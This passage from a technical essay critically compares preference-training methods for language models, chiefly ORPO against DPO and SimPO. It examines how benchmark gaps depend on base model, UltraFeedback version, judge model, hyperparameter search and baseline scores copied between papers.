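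Hong also stresses in the summary that the ORPO models were trained on 61,000 conversations, against roughly 270,000 for Zephyr. Mistral-ORPO-β scored 7.00 on the follow-up questions of MT-Bench, against 6.98 for Zephyr β, without any multi-turn training data. Matching a well-regarded model with about a quarter of the data and a simpler procedure is a real achievement, and the leaderboard scores support a claim of parity much better than a claim of superiority. Practitioners adopted the method quickly. Hugging Face added it to its training library, and its *ORPO Trainer* page credits the contribution to three people, two of whom, Kashif Rasul and Lewis Tunstall, had worked on Zephyr.

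### What a fair SFT baseline would have been

ORPO's wins over SFT are the most consistent result in the paper, but they too rely on a baseline trained for one epoch. The natural control is ORPO with λ set to zero, which is plain SFT on the chosen answers. It would use the same learning rate, ten-epoch limit and rule for choosing a checkpoint as ORPO, so only the penalty would differ. Hong and colleagues did not include zero when they compared values of λ on Mistral.

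The control matters because the penalty was small in the runs that produced the main results. As worked out earlier, for a pair whose answers both have an average token probability of 0.2, ORPO at Mistral's λ of 0.1 pushes the rejected answer down only about 6% as strongly as it pushes the chosen one up. The figure is 11% at Llama-2's λ and 14% at Phi-2's. The experiment in which ORPO lowered the probability of rejected answers while SFT raised it used a λ of 1.0. At 0.1, the value used for both Mistral models, the probability of rejected answers did not fall.

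This makes the Llama-2 result harder to explain. One epoch of SFT gave unusable outputs, while up to ten epochs of a loss that is mostly SFT, on the same chosen answers and at a similar learning rate, gave a good model. Longer training or a fault in the SFT run seems more likely to explain the difference than a push of 11% on the rejected answers.

More SFT is not always better, however, and here the evidence favours ORPO. Tunstall and colleagues' Mistral model scored 85.65% on AlpacaEval 1.0 after SFT on UltraChat. One more epoch of SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers lowered the score to 78.54%. Mistral-ORPO-α, which was trained on the same top-rated answers with a penalty on the rejected ones, scored 87.92%. If the two evaluations are comparable, imitating the top-rated answers is not enough to explain ORPO's score, and even a weak penalty may help. But the ORPO model's lead over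 the SFT model trained only on UltraChat, which used no preference data, is 2.3 points with a standard error of 1.7.

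## The 2024 SimPO paper: the same methods on Mistral and on Llama

Hong and colleagues did not train their own DPO model on Mistral 7B, and Llama 3 was not yet out when they released the ORPO paper. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) later compared DPO, ORPO and several other methods on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Its main purpose was to introduce SimPO, which had the highest length-controlled (LC) win rate in all four settings. But SimPO is a two-stage method, so the DPO and ORPO scores matter more for comparing one-stage and two-stage alignment. DPO's lead over ORPO on LC win rate ranges from 0.4 to 11.8 points across these settings.

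### The four settings

In the two base settings, Meng and colleagues followed Zephyr's recipe, running SFT on UltraChat and then preference training on UltraFeedback. In the two instruct settings, they started from the instruct models that Mistral AI and Meta released and did no SFT of their own. These models are stronger, but outsiders don't know exactly how their makers trained them.

The instruct settings also use different preference pairs. Meng and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had each instruct model write five new answers to every prompt. They scored the answers with PairRM, a model that ranks answers, and used the highest-scoring as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. They did this to train each model on answers it might write itself.

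| Setting | Start of preference training | Preference pairs | Sampling temperature on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | Mistral 7B after SFT on UltraChat | UltraFeedback | 0.7 |
| Mistral instruct | Mistral AI's instruct model | its own answers, ranked by PairRM | 0.5 |
| Llama base | Llama 3 8B after SFT on UltraChat | UltraFeedback | 0.9 |
| Llama instruct | Meta's instruct model | its own answers, ranked by PairRM | 0.9 |

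The base and instruct settings therefore differ in both starting model and data, so either could cause a difference in their results. The two instruct settings also use different data, because each model wrote its own answers.

The last column shows a smaller confound, temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. Meng and colleagues chose 0.9 for Llama base by trying five temperatures with the DPO model, and used it for every method. This may have helped DPO slightly on AlpacaEval 2. The choice of temperature can't have affected Arena-Hard, where all models output the most probable token at each step.

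### How DPO's lead over ORPO changes

"Start" is the score of the model before preference training, and a negative lead means that ORPO scored higher.

| Setting | LC: start | LC: DPO | LC: ORPO | LC: DPO's lead | Arena-Hard: start | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: ORPO | Arena-Hard: DPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 10.4 | 7.0 | 3.4 |
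| Mistral instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 24.5 | 2.3 | 12.6 | 16.3 | 20.8 | −4.5 |
| Llama base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 12.2 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 10.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 28.5 | 11.8 | 22.3 | 32.6 | 25.8 | 6.8 |

The SimPO paper's scores, all from one research group, could have led to a different conclusion about ORPO in each of the four settings. A paper that tested only Mistral base could have reported that ORPO matches DPO on AlpacaEval 2, much as Hong and colleagues had concluded from the Zephyr comparison. One that tested only Mistral instruct might have reported that ORPO beats DPO on the harder benchmark. One that tested only Llama base would have found DPO clearly better on both benchmarks, and one that tested only Llama instruct might have concluded that ORPO hardly improves a good model.

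The LC gap widens down the table mainly because DPO's gain over the starting model grows, from 6.7 points to 9.7, 12.0 and then 14.3. ORPO gains 6.3, 7.4 and 6.0 points in the first three settings and only 2.5 in the last.

DPO's 2.3-point LC lead over ORPO on Mistral instruct comes entirely from the length correction. Both methods have a raw win rate of 24.9%, but ORPO's answers are about 12% longer, and the correction raises DPO's score to 26.8% and lowers ORPO's to 24.5%. On Mistral base, the raw win rates are also nearly equal, at 12.5% for DPO and 12.2% for ORPO. On Llama, DPO's raw win rate is 4.9 points higher for base and 10.5 points higher for instruct. These leads are about 3.5 and 5.5 times their standard errors, so the choice of prompts is very unlikely to explain them.

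ORPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard also looks too large to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. The 95% confidence intervals are 19.1 to 22.5 for ORPO and 15.2 to 18.0 for DPO. Length is not a good explanation either, because ORPO's answers on this benchmark are only about 2% longer.

ORPO's lead over DPO in this setting may have more to do with DPO than with ORPO. Meng and colleagues tested nine methods, and on Arena-Hard the five that need no reference model all ranked above the four that use one. DPO came seventh. In the other three settings, DPO beat every method without a reference model except SimPO. The reference model may have hurt DPO's performance in this one setting, or this particular DPO run may have been weak. We can't tell which from a single run per method.

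In every setting, DPO and ORPO score within 0.1 points of each other on MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale, with GPT-4 as the judge. Meng and colleagues think small differences on this benchmark may be random, since it has only 80 questions.

### The choice of Mistral or Llama

DPO's LC lead is 5.6 points larger on Llama than on Mistral in the base settings and 9.5 points larger in the instruct settings. The paper gives standard deviations for raw win rates, where the lead grows by 4.6 points in the base settings (standard error about 2.0) and 10.5 points in the instruct settings (standard error about 2.7). Prompt sampling alone probably doesn't explain the increase in the base settings, and it almost certainly doesn't explain the one in the instruct settings.

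Even so, neither pair of settings changes only the model. In the base settings, Meng and colleagues used Mistral-ORPO-β, which Hong and colleagues had already released, as the ORPO model for Mistral instead of training their own. Its LC and raw win rates match those in KAIST AI's repository and model card. Princeton NLP's *SimPO* collection of released models contains ORPO models for the other three settings but none for Mistral base.

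Mistral-ORPO-β used the cleaned preference pairs and had no UltraChat stage, so the Mistral base row compares a one-stage run with a two-stage run. In the Llama base row, both methods start from an SFT model. The two rows differ in the model, how the researchers used ORPO, the version of the preference data and who chose the settings.

The instruct settings avoid this problem because Meng and colleagues trained both ORPO models themselves and searched the same hyperparameter ranges. But the two models had different earlier instruction training, and each model's preference pairs were built from its own answers.

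Still, DPO's lead grows in both pairs of settings, and the two pairs have different confounds. Two unrelated confounds are unlikely to have produced the same change, so the choice of Mistral or Llama probably does affect the gap. We can't tell from these runs how much of the 5.6 or 9.5 points is due to the model alone.

### New labels for the Llama instruct pairs

In the revised version of the paper, Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama instruct setting with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, in place of PairRM. They kept the same starting model, so this experiment comes closer to changing only the data.

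| Method | LC, PairRM labels | LC, ArmoRM labels | Arena-Hard, PairRM labels | Arena-Hard, ArmoRM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | 32.6 | 35.2 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 38.1 | 25.8 | 28.2 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | 33.8 | 36.5 |

ORPO's gain over the starting model rose from 2.5 points to 12.1. Its poor result in the original Llama instruct setting was therefore largely due to the labels, and it would have been wrong to conclude that ORPO hardly improves a strong model. DPO also benefited, so its LC lead over ORPO fell only from 11.8 points to 10.1, and its lead on raw win rate grew from 10.5 to 13.7.

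Changing the labels affects scores almost as much as changing the method. An ORPO model with the new labels is only 2.2 points behind a DPO model with the old ones. A DPO model with the new labels beats SimPO with the old ones by 3.5 points, which reverses the paper's main ranking. Later papers that reuse these settings could easily mix up the two versions' scores, because the versions have nearly the same name.

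Meng and colleagues conclude from the relabeled runs that a strong starting model and better data reduce the differences between algorithms. DPO and SimPO fit that conclusion, since both have a raw win rate of 47.5% with the new labels, but ORPO, at 33.8%, doesn't.

### How the baselines were tuned

Meng and colleagues warn that earlier research may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported baselines that were too weak. They found that the best learning rate differs between methods and that the choice of rate has a large effect on benchmark scores. For each method they searched four learning rates: 3 × 10⁻⁷, 5 × 10⁻⁷, 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶. The table lists the ranges for each method's own constants, and its last column gives the number of runs per setting if they tried every combination.

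| Method | Values searched | Combinations with four learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | β: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 12 |
| ORPO | λ: 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 | 16 |
| R-DPO | β: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1; length penalty: 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 | 48 |
| SimPO | β: 2.0, 2.5; γ: 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 48 |

This is much more tuning than DPO received in the ORPO paper, where it had one learning rate and one β. SimPO has four times as many combinations as DPO because of its extra constant, γ, so its search has more chances of a lucky result. But the advantage from luck alone is small. If all combinations were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the best of 48 would on average beat the best of 12 by about 0.6 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is about 0.9 points, while SimPO's LC lead over DPO is between 3.8 and 6.4 points.

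R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length penalty, had a hyperparameter search as large as SimPO's and performed about as well as DPO. Its LC win rate was higher than DPO's in three of the four original settings, by 2.3, 0.5 and 0.8 points, and lower by 0.6 points in the fourth. Apart from SimPO, no other method beat DPO on LC win rate in any of these settings. Meng and colleagues conclude that many DPO variants have no practical advantage over standard DPO, although several of those variants had appeared in papers that claimed improvements on it.

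The range of a search matters more than the number of values in it, and the DPO search probably didn't go low enough. The lowest β that Meng and colleagues tried was 0.01. Gorbatovski and colleagues later searched down to 0.001 and got their best DPO results at 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and at 0.005 on Mistral 7B. At β = 0.003, a preference pair keeps influencing training until its margin is more than three times as large as at 0.01. There is a hint of this in the SimPO paper, where Meng and colleagues found that a smaller β can improve the AlpacaEval 2 score in the Mistral base setting.

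The later values come from slightly different set-ups. Llama 3.1 is a newer model than Llama 3, and Gorbatovski and colleagues used a lower learning rate for SFT. Their best β on a smaller, 3-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.01, which is inside the earlier range, but both results for models of the size that Meng and colleagues used are below that range. If DPO was undertuned because the range left out these lower values, its true lead over ORPO is larger than Meng and colleagues reported, and SimPO's true lead over DPO is smaller.

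SimPO's own search was also incomplete. The best γ was at the top of the range on Mistral base (1.6) and at the bottom on Mistral instruct (0.3). For the relabeled Llama instruct pairs, Meng and colleagues used β = 10 and γ = 3, both far outside the original ranges. Each of the four learning rates in the search was best for SimPO in one of the four original settings, so a rate tuned in one setting would not have been the best in any other.

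Meng and colleagues searched much less over the number of epochs. After preliminary experiments with one, two and three, they fixed it at one for all methods, along with a batch size of 128, and they describe this as generally the best choice. One epoch is unusually short for ORPO. Hong and colleagues had used up to ten to train some models with it, and Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best one-stage results with two.

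### Starting ORPO from an SFT model

In a footnote to the revised version, Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ORPO can train directly on preference data without an SFT stage. They write that they started it from the same SFT models as the other methods "for fair comparisons", and that this gave better results than starting from the base model. The footnote's account does not fit the Mistral base row, whose ORPO model had no separate SFT stage.

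There are good reasons to start ORPO from the same SFT model as DPO. If ORPO had started from Llama 3 8B, the DPO model would have had about 200,000 more training conversations, and a reader could have attributed DPO's whole lead to the extra data. With a shared starting point, both models have been trained on UltraChat and UltraFeedback, so a difference in scores has fewer possible causes. The comparison also matches the situation of a developer who already has a good SFT model and only needs to decide what to run next. In the instruct settings there was no real alternative, because the makers had already trained those models to follow instructions.

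The objection is that a run of ORPO after SFT can't test ORPO's main claim, which was that the SFT stage is unnecessary. Such a run takes as many stages as DPO and loses part of ORPO's saving in compute. The Llama base comparison tests whether ORPO's loss works well as a second stage, and a poor result there doesn't mean that one-stage training is poor.

Meng and colleagues report in a footnote that ORPO did worse when they started from the base model, which would mean they gave it the better starting point. But they give no scores, and a low learning rate may explain the result. The highest rate in their stated search was 1 × 10⁻⁶, a sixth of the lowest rate that Hong and colleagues or Gorbatovski and colleagues used for ORPO from a base model. If Meng and colleagues kept to their usual range when they started from the base model, the rate was too low for ORPO to learn the format of a chat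 answer in one epoch, and it would have done badly for that reason.

Gorbatovski and colleagues got the opposite result with Llama 3.1 8B. Training with the full ORPO loss gave an LC win rate of 14.8% when it started from the base model and 13.4% when it started from an SFT model. The difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, and their SFT model was trained on UltraFeedback's chosen answers instead of UltraChat, so the SFT stage added no new text. Their result makes it hard to assume that an SFT start always helps ORPO, but it doesn't refute the footnote. Their best learning rate from the SFT model was 1 × 10⁻⁶, the highest they tried for that stage and also the highest in the SimPO paper. ORPO might have done better in both studies with a higher rate.

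The Mistral base row is the SimPO paper's only direct comparison of one-stage and two-stage training. ORPO used fewer than a third as many training examples as SFT plus DPO and came within 0.4 points of it on LC win rate. This agrees with the rough parity in the ORPO paper, but it is hardly independent evidence because both papers evaluate the same ORPO model. The SimPO paper adds Arena-Hard scores, on which DPO leads ORPO by 10.4% to 7.0%, with confidence intervals that don't overlap.

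### What the SFT term costs and what it preserves

ORPO's loss includes an SFT term even when training starts from an SFT model, so most of each update may go toward imitating the chosen answers, which the model itself had written in the instruct settings. DPO and SimPO have no such term, so their whole update goes toward separating the chosen answer from the rejected one.

Meng and colleagues added an SFT term to SimPO in the relabeled Llama instruct setting, and the LC win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. ORPO scored 38.1% in the same setting, so the added term alone produced 12.3 of the 15.6 points between SimPO and ORPO. This is one experiment on one model, and the size of the drop presumably depends on the term's weight. But it suggests that much of ORPO's deficit on Llama instruct comes from continuing to imitate answers after SFT, and less from the odds ratio. A one-stage run from a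 base model still needs the term because nothing else teaches the model how to answer.

The same term seems to protect other abilities. Meng and colleagues also tested their models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose definite answers can be checked without a judge model.

| Setting | GSM8K: start | GSM8K: DPO | GSM8K: ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 42.2 |
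| Mistral instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 36.9 |
| Llama base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 50.0 |
| Llama instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 64.6 |

ORPO beats DPO on GSM8K by 11 to 20 points in three of the four settings. The 20-point lead on Mistral base is the least informative, because that ORPO model skipped SFT on UltraChat and so didn't start from the model whose starting score is in the table. On Llama, both methods started from the same model. In the base setting, DPO lost 7.6 points and ORPO gained 3.7. In the instruct setting, DPO lost 18.9 points and ORPO lost 4.1. Meng and colleagues suspect that the SFT term explains the difference. Adding that term to SimPO raised its GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1%, which supports their explanation.

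Mistral instruct is again the exception, as the only setting where DPO beats ORPO at mathematics and the only one where ORPO beats DPO on Arena-Hard. Average scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, including GSM8K, follow the same pattern as the mathematics scores. ORPO leads by 1.1 to 3.7 points in three settings, and DPO leads by 1.6 on Mistral instruct. In every setting, the method that wins on Arena-Hard has the lower average on these six tests.

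## UltraFeedback versions and baseline scores carried from paper to paper

Meng and colleagues' relabeled runs showed that ORPO's score can depend heavily on the training pairs, and "UltraFeedback" can mean any of several datasets that share prompts but differ in answers, labels or both. Later papers have also reused the SimPO paper's scores along with its data, so a results table printed in 2026 can consist largely of runs from 2024.

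### How Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback

Cui and colleagues released UltraFeedback in 2023. They took prompts from six existing collections, including UltraChat, ShareGPT (conversations that ChatGPT users had posted) and TruthfulQA (a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions). For each prompt, they drew four models from a pool of 17, ranging from small open models to GPT-4, and had each write an answer. GPT-4 then rated every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave it an overall score.

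One of two known flaws in the first release of UltraFeedback was that about 2,600 answers had an overall score of 10, when many of them should have had a 1. This error can turn the worst of a prompt's four answers into the chosen one, though it affected at most about 4% of prompts. Cui and colleagues corrected the scores in December 2023, after Zephyr's release.

The other flaw was that UltraFeedback included some TruthfulQA prompts. A model trained on them has already seen part of the test, so its TruthfulQA score is unreliable. Meng and colleagues found that preference training usually raised this score, in some cases by more than 10 points, and they suspect that the data contains examples that emphasize truthfulness. Such a rise is hard to interpret unless the copy of UltraFeedback used for training excluded the TruthfulQA prompts.

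### From four answers to one pair

DPO and ORPO need pairs, and each version of the dataset makes them differently.

| Version | Who wrote the answers | How the pair is formed | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | pool of 17 models | no pairs, only four scored answers | source of the other versions |
| Binarized, by Hugging Face | same pool | highest overall score against a random one of the other three | Zephyr, SimPO paper's base settings |
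| Cleaned, by Argilla | same pool | as above, but ranked by the average of the four ratings, without TruthfulQA prompts | Mistral-ORPO-β |
| Regenerated, PairRM labels | the instruct model that is about to be trained | best against worst of five | SimPO paper's instruct settings |
| Regenerated, ArmoRM labels | the instruct model that is about to be trained | best against worst of five | SimPO paper's relabeled Llama setting |

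In the binarized and cleaned versions, the two answers usually come from different models, so the chosen answer is often simply the one from the stronger model. In the regenerated versions, one model wrote both answers, and only the prompts come from Cui and colleagues.

Even researchers who use these versions can mix up their origins. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) say in *Triple Preference Optimization* that the answers in the ArmoRM version were generated by a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned on UltraChat. According to Meng and colleagues, who made the dataset, the answers were generated by Meta's instruct model.

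Saeidi and colleagues also made their own version from the original data. For each prompt, their method, TPO, needs a "gold" answer to imitate and a preferred and a rejected answer to compare. They kept only prompts where these three answers differed by at least half a point in overall score, which reduced 60,000 prompts to 40,000. The filtered dataset has fewer near-ties than the binarized version, and scores from models trained on the two are not comparable.

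### GPT-4 as labeler and GPT models as judges

AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all use GPT models as judges, and GPT-4 also produced UltraFeedback's labels. A model trained on those labels learns to write what GPT-4 rates highly, including any length or layout it favors, and a closely related model then grades the output. This probably raises scores for every method, but most for those that fit the labels most closely. The regenerated versions reduce this overlap but don't remove it, because PairRM and ArmoRM were both trained partly on UltraFeedback's ratings.

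Benchmarks with known answers offer a partial check. Saeidi and colleagues trained models with DPO and ORPO on four amounts of their filtered data, starting both methods from the same SFT model each time. They tested the models on Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and MixEval-Hard. MixEval-Hard has 1,000 hard questions with known answers, and GPT-3.5 only checks whether a model's answer matches the known one.

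| Training prompts | MT-Bench: DPO | MT-Bench: ORPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: ORPO | MixEval-Hard: DPO | MixEval-Hard: ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5.5 | 5.0 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 | 26.9 | 28.3 |
| 10,000 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 6.1 | below 0.5 | 25.9 | 27.4 |
| 20,000 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 2.0 | below 0.5 | 30.1 | 28.9 |
| 40,000 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 27.7 |

DPO never scores below ORPO when a GPT model judges quality, but ORPO leads in three of four comparisons based on known answers. The overlap between labeler and judge could explain this pattern, but so could ORPO's SFT term, which seems to protect other abilities. The MixEval-Hard gaps are also small, 1.2 to 2.3 points with a standard error of about 2.

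Changing the judge can reorder methods even when the trained models stay the same. Among Meng and colleagues' relabeled Llama models, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, SimPO scored 1.3 points higher than DPO on Arena-Hard, and DPO scored 7.0 points higher than ORPO. Saeidi and colleagues downloaded the same models and judged them with GPT-4o. DPO then scored 40.9%, SimPO 35.1% and ORPO 34.8%. SimPO now trailed DPO by 5.8 points, while DPO's lead over ORPO barely changed, at 6.1. The two teams also generated the answers separately, so the judge may not explain all of the shift.

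Correcting for style can also change which method scores higher. *AlphaDPO* (2024), which introduced a variant of SimPO, gives Arena-Hard scores with and without a style correction. On the relabeled Llama pairs, DPO leads ORPO 33.9% to 30.4% on the raw win rate but trails it 26.1% to 28.8% after the correction. The correction doesn't change their order in the paper's three other settings.

### The same chosen answers in two roles

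In the usual two-stage recipe, the model learns to imitate UltraChat during SFT, and UltraFeedback's chosen answers enter only through DPO's loss, as the better half of each pair. An ORPO model trained from a base model learns to imitate those chosen answers directly. Two models trained on the same preference dataset can therefore differ in whose writing they imitate, and a judge from the GPT family may well favor the one that imitates the answers GPT-4 rated best.

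Direct imitation doesn't always help. Tunstall and colleagues' Mistral model scored lower on AlpacaEval after they added an epoch of SFT on the top-rated answers. But the difference in roles is still a confound, and a fair comparison would have one-stage and two-stage methods imitate the same text. Saeidi and colleagues did this in their base setting by using SFT on the gold answers for the two-stage methods.

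### Settings that suit one dataset

When most researchers develop methods on the same 60,000 prompts and test them on the same benchmarks, they keep the methods and defaults that work there. These may work less well on other data. The best settings change even between versions of UltraFeedback. Meng and colleagues, for example, raised SimPO's β from 2.5 to 10 after relabeling the Llama pairs.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, set out to make this kind of tuning easier. Their loss compares the two answers through the ratio

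( log m(c) − log m(r) ) / | log m(c) + log m(r) |,

where m is again an answer's average token probability, and pushes this ratio up to a target ξ. They compute the ratio for every pair before training and set ξ at a fixed percentile of the results. For pairs labeled by ArmoRM, a strong reward model, they use the 95th percentile, and for pairs labeled by PairRM the 99.9th.

The choice between those percentiles can greatly affect the LC win rate, which falls from 57.5% to 19.2% with the 99.9th on the relabeled Llama pairs. With the 95th on the Mistral pairs, it falls from 33.2% to 29.3%, below the paper's score for SimPO. Fan and colleagues argue that developers can choose the percentile based on the reward model's strength, but their evidence comes mainly from the four regenerated datasets on which they also report their results. Developers can't tell the category from the ratios alone, because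 the 95th percentile of the ratios is similar for the original Llama pairs (0.33) and the relabeled ones (0.35).

Later papers also reuse earlier search ranges. *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) and Fan and colleagues list the same three β values for DPO as the SimPO paper. Even the lowest of these was probably too high, so the later tables may compare new methods with the same undertuned DPO baseline.

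### SimPER: a new method against copied scores

SimPER's loss is m(r) − m(c), with no β, λ or γ to tune. Xiao and colleagues ran it after SFT, so it is a two-stage method. They used the SimPO paper's four settings to compare it with the starting model and six other preference methods, which did not include ORPO. Only the SimPER row in their main results table is new. The other seven rows contain 84 scores on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, all of which match the SimPO paper's to the last printed digit.

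New training runs would not produce this agreement, and neither would re-evaluating the same models, because AlpacaEval answers involve random sampling. Xiao and colleagues nonetheless write that they "thoroughly tuned the hyperparameters for each baseline", a sentence that appears almost word for word in the SimPO paper.

The SimPER table repeats an apparent mix-up from the SimPO paper's main table, which makes the copying even clearer. On Llama base, the SimPO main table gives SLiC-HF, a ranking method with an SFT term, an LC win rate of 12.3% and a raw win rate of 13.7%. The SimPO appendix gives those two scores to CPO instead. The appendix is probably right, because the CPO model's answers were much longer in that setting, and long answers tend to push the raw win rate above the LC win rate.

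The SimPER paper also misreports DPO's GSM8K score on Mistral instruct, in SimPER's favor. It gives 35.25%, which is SimPO's score in the original, instead of 40.33%. SimPER scored 40.11%, so it seems to beat DPO by almost 5 points, but with the correct figure the two are about level.

SimPER's LC lead over SimPO is 0.9 points on Mistral base, 3.2 on Llama base, 3.8 on Llama instruct and 5.7 on Mistral instruct. One team trained and evaluated SimPER and another did the same for SimPO, so these gaps include any differences in their software, sampling or judging.

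Fan and colleagues later trained SimPER on Mistral instruct and got an LC win rate of 24.3%, while the SimPER paper reports 37.8%. The lower score would put SimPER 7.8 points behind SimPO's original 32.1%. The rerun isn't decisive, because they used their own method's learning rate instead of searching for SimPER's best one, and a low SimPER score would favor their method. Still, the 13.5-point difference between the two SimPER runs is larger than any gain in LC win rate that either paper claims over SimPO, even though SimPER has almost nothing to tune.

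### AlphaDPO and ξ-DPO: a different set of baselines

*AlphaDPO* uses the same regenerated pairs as the SimPO paper but reports different baseline scores. Both papers include the unmodified instruct models, so their results show how much scores vary without any new training. Meta's model has an LC win rate of 26.0% in the SimPO paper and 24.0% in *AlphaDPO*, while Mistral AI's model has 17.1% in the SimPO paper and 19.0% in *AlphaDPO*. Generating and judging new answers can therefore shift a score by about 2 points.

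| Setting | DPO, Meng and colleagues | DPO, *AlphaDPO* | ORPO, Meng and colleagues | ORPO, *AlphaDPO* | DPO's lead, Meng and colleagues | DPO's lead, *AlphaDPO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral instruct | 26.8 | 20.3 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 2.3 | −3.7 |
| Llama instruct | 40.3 | 40.2 | 28.5 | 31.6 | 11.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama instruct, relabeled | 48.2 | 51.9 | 38.1 | 36.5 | 10.1 | 15.4 |

On Mistral instruct, the order of DPO and ORPO reverses between the two papers. DPO's score drops by 6.5 points even though the unmodified model's score rises, so the drop probably comes from a separately trained DPO model rather than from the evaluation. On Llama, DPO stays well ahead in both papers, but its lead changes by 3 to 5 points.

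Whether ORPO beats DPO on Mistral therefore depends on which paper's baselines a later author copies, and the author may not realize this. Fan and colleagues used the AlphaDPO scores for AlpacaEval 2. All nine of their comparison rows (eight methods and the unmodified models) match AlphaDPO's in all four settings, 72 numbers in total. Their MT-Bench scores for Llama and Mistral match the SimPO paper instead. If the two papers did train separate DPO models, the DPO row for Mistral instruct combines one model's AlpacaEval 2 score with another's MT-Bench score.

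ξ-DPO's LC lead over AlphaDPO is 0.5 points on Llama instruct, 0.9 on Mistral instruct and 2.0 on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. On the relabeled Llama pairs it is 1.2 points behind. None of these differences exceeds the 2-point shift seen with the unmodified models. The claimed gain over SimPO depends on the source of the baseline: on Mistral instruct it is 3.0 points against AlphaDPO's figure for SimPO and 1.1 against the figure in the SimPO paper.

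In one experiment, Fan and colleagues trained models themselves with both ξ-DPO and SimPO to write database queries. The score was the share of queries that returned the correct result, so no judge model was involved. ξ-DPO scored 69.0% and SimPO 68.7%, even though they used SimPO's original settings without tuning them for the task.

### Triple Preference Optimization: reruns, downloads and copies

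TPO is a one-stage method when it starts from a base model. Its loss adds an SFT term on the gold answer to a DPO-like term without a reference model:

TPO loss = −log σ( β × ( log p(c) − log p(r) ) ) − α × log p(gold),

where α weights the SFT term. Saeidi and colleagues tested it in a base setting and an instruct setting, and their baselines came from different places in each.

In the instruct setting, they downloaded the models that Meng and colleagues had trained on the relabeled Llama pairs. They evaluated them on MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, MixEval-Hard and MMLU-Pro (a test of knowledge and reasoning), but copied the GSM8K and MMLU scores from the SimPO paper. Downloading the models allows the same judge to score all methods, which is an improvement on copying scores. On Arena-Hard, the best of three TPO variants leads DPO by 1.5 points.

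On GSM8K, that variant leads DPO by 23.3 points, but this compares a new measurement for TPO with a copied one for DPO. Meng and colleagues had warned that a mismatched chat template (the formatting around each question) might have affected their mathematics scores. The table also contains a copying error for ORPO, the most relevant competitor. It lists ORPO's GSM8K score as 63.4%, which is its score on ARC, a set of science questions. The SimPO paper reports 66.7% for ORPO on GSM8K.

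In the base setting, by contrast, Saeidi and colleagues trained every method themselves at each of the four dataset sizes. TPO trained the Llama base model on the gold, preferred and rejected answers in one run, while the two-stage methods started with SFT on the gold answers and then trained on the preference pairs. This setting is therefore a better test of one-stage against two-stage training than any comparison with copied scores. With 10,000 prompts, TPO beat DPO by 15.5 points on GSM8K.

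The weak point in Saeidi and colleagues' comparison of DPO and TPO is the SFT stage. Their SFT model, trained on 10,000 gold answers, scored 59.1% on MMLU and 27.7% on GSM8K. Meng and colleagues' Llama 3 8B model scored 64.9% and 46.3% after SFT on UltraChat. DPO started from the weaker SFT model and reached only 59.4% on MMLU, while TPO skipped SFT and scored 65.3%. Saeidi and colleagues also tried DPO from SFT models trained on more gold answers, keeping the same 10,000 preference pairs.

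| Method | Gold answers used | GSM8K | MMLU | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | 10,000 | 36.7 | 59.4 | 6.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 20,000 | 49.8 | 63.0 | 7.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 40,000 | 46.8 | 62.3 | 7.8 |
| TPO | 10,000 | 52.2 | 65.3 | 6.7 |

With a different SFT model, TPO's GSM8K lead falls from 15.5 points to 2.4, and DPO scores higher on Arena-Hard. Saeidi and colleagues see this as evidence that TPO needs less data, and TPO matches or beats DPO on most of their benchmarks with half as many gold answers. But 10,000 more chat answers are unlikely to teach a model much school mathematics. More plausibly, the smaller SFT runs damaged abilities the base model already had, in which case most of the 15.5-point lead comes from how those runs were set up.

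### The case for shared data and shared baselines

Meng and colleagues encouraged other researchers to adopt their four settings "for better and fairer comparisons". If every paper used its own preference pairs, results would not be comparable across papers. Rerunning everything would also be expensive, since trying every combination in the SimPO paper's search ranges would take 244 training runs per setting, or almost 1,000 across all four, which few university groups can afford. A score copied from a careful search may even be fairer to an old method than a hurried rerun with one learning rate, as the SimPER rerun on Mistral suggests.

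Shared data removes only one confound, however. Copied scores still depend on the first team's software, sampling and judging, and on how thoroughly that team tuned the baseline. They also aren't independent confirmation. SimPER repeats the SimPO paper's result for DPO, so both papers report the same DPO run.

Some of this takes little work to check. Authors who copy baselines could evaluate the unmodified starting model themselves and report its score beside the copied one, which would expose shifts like the 2-point difference between AlphaDPO and the SimPO paper. Where the earlier team released its models, authors can score those under their own judge. Testing whether a ranking holds beyond UltraFeedback's prompts takes more work, because it requires training both methods again on different data.

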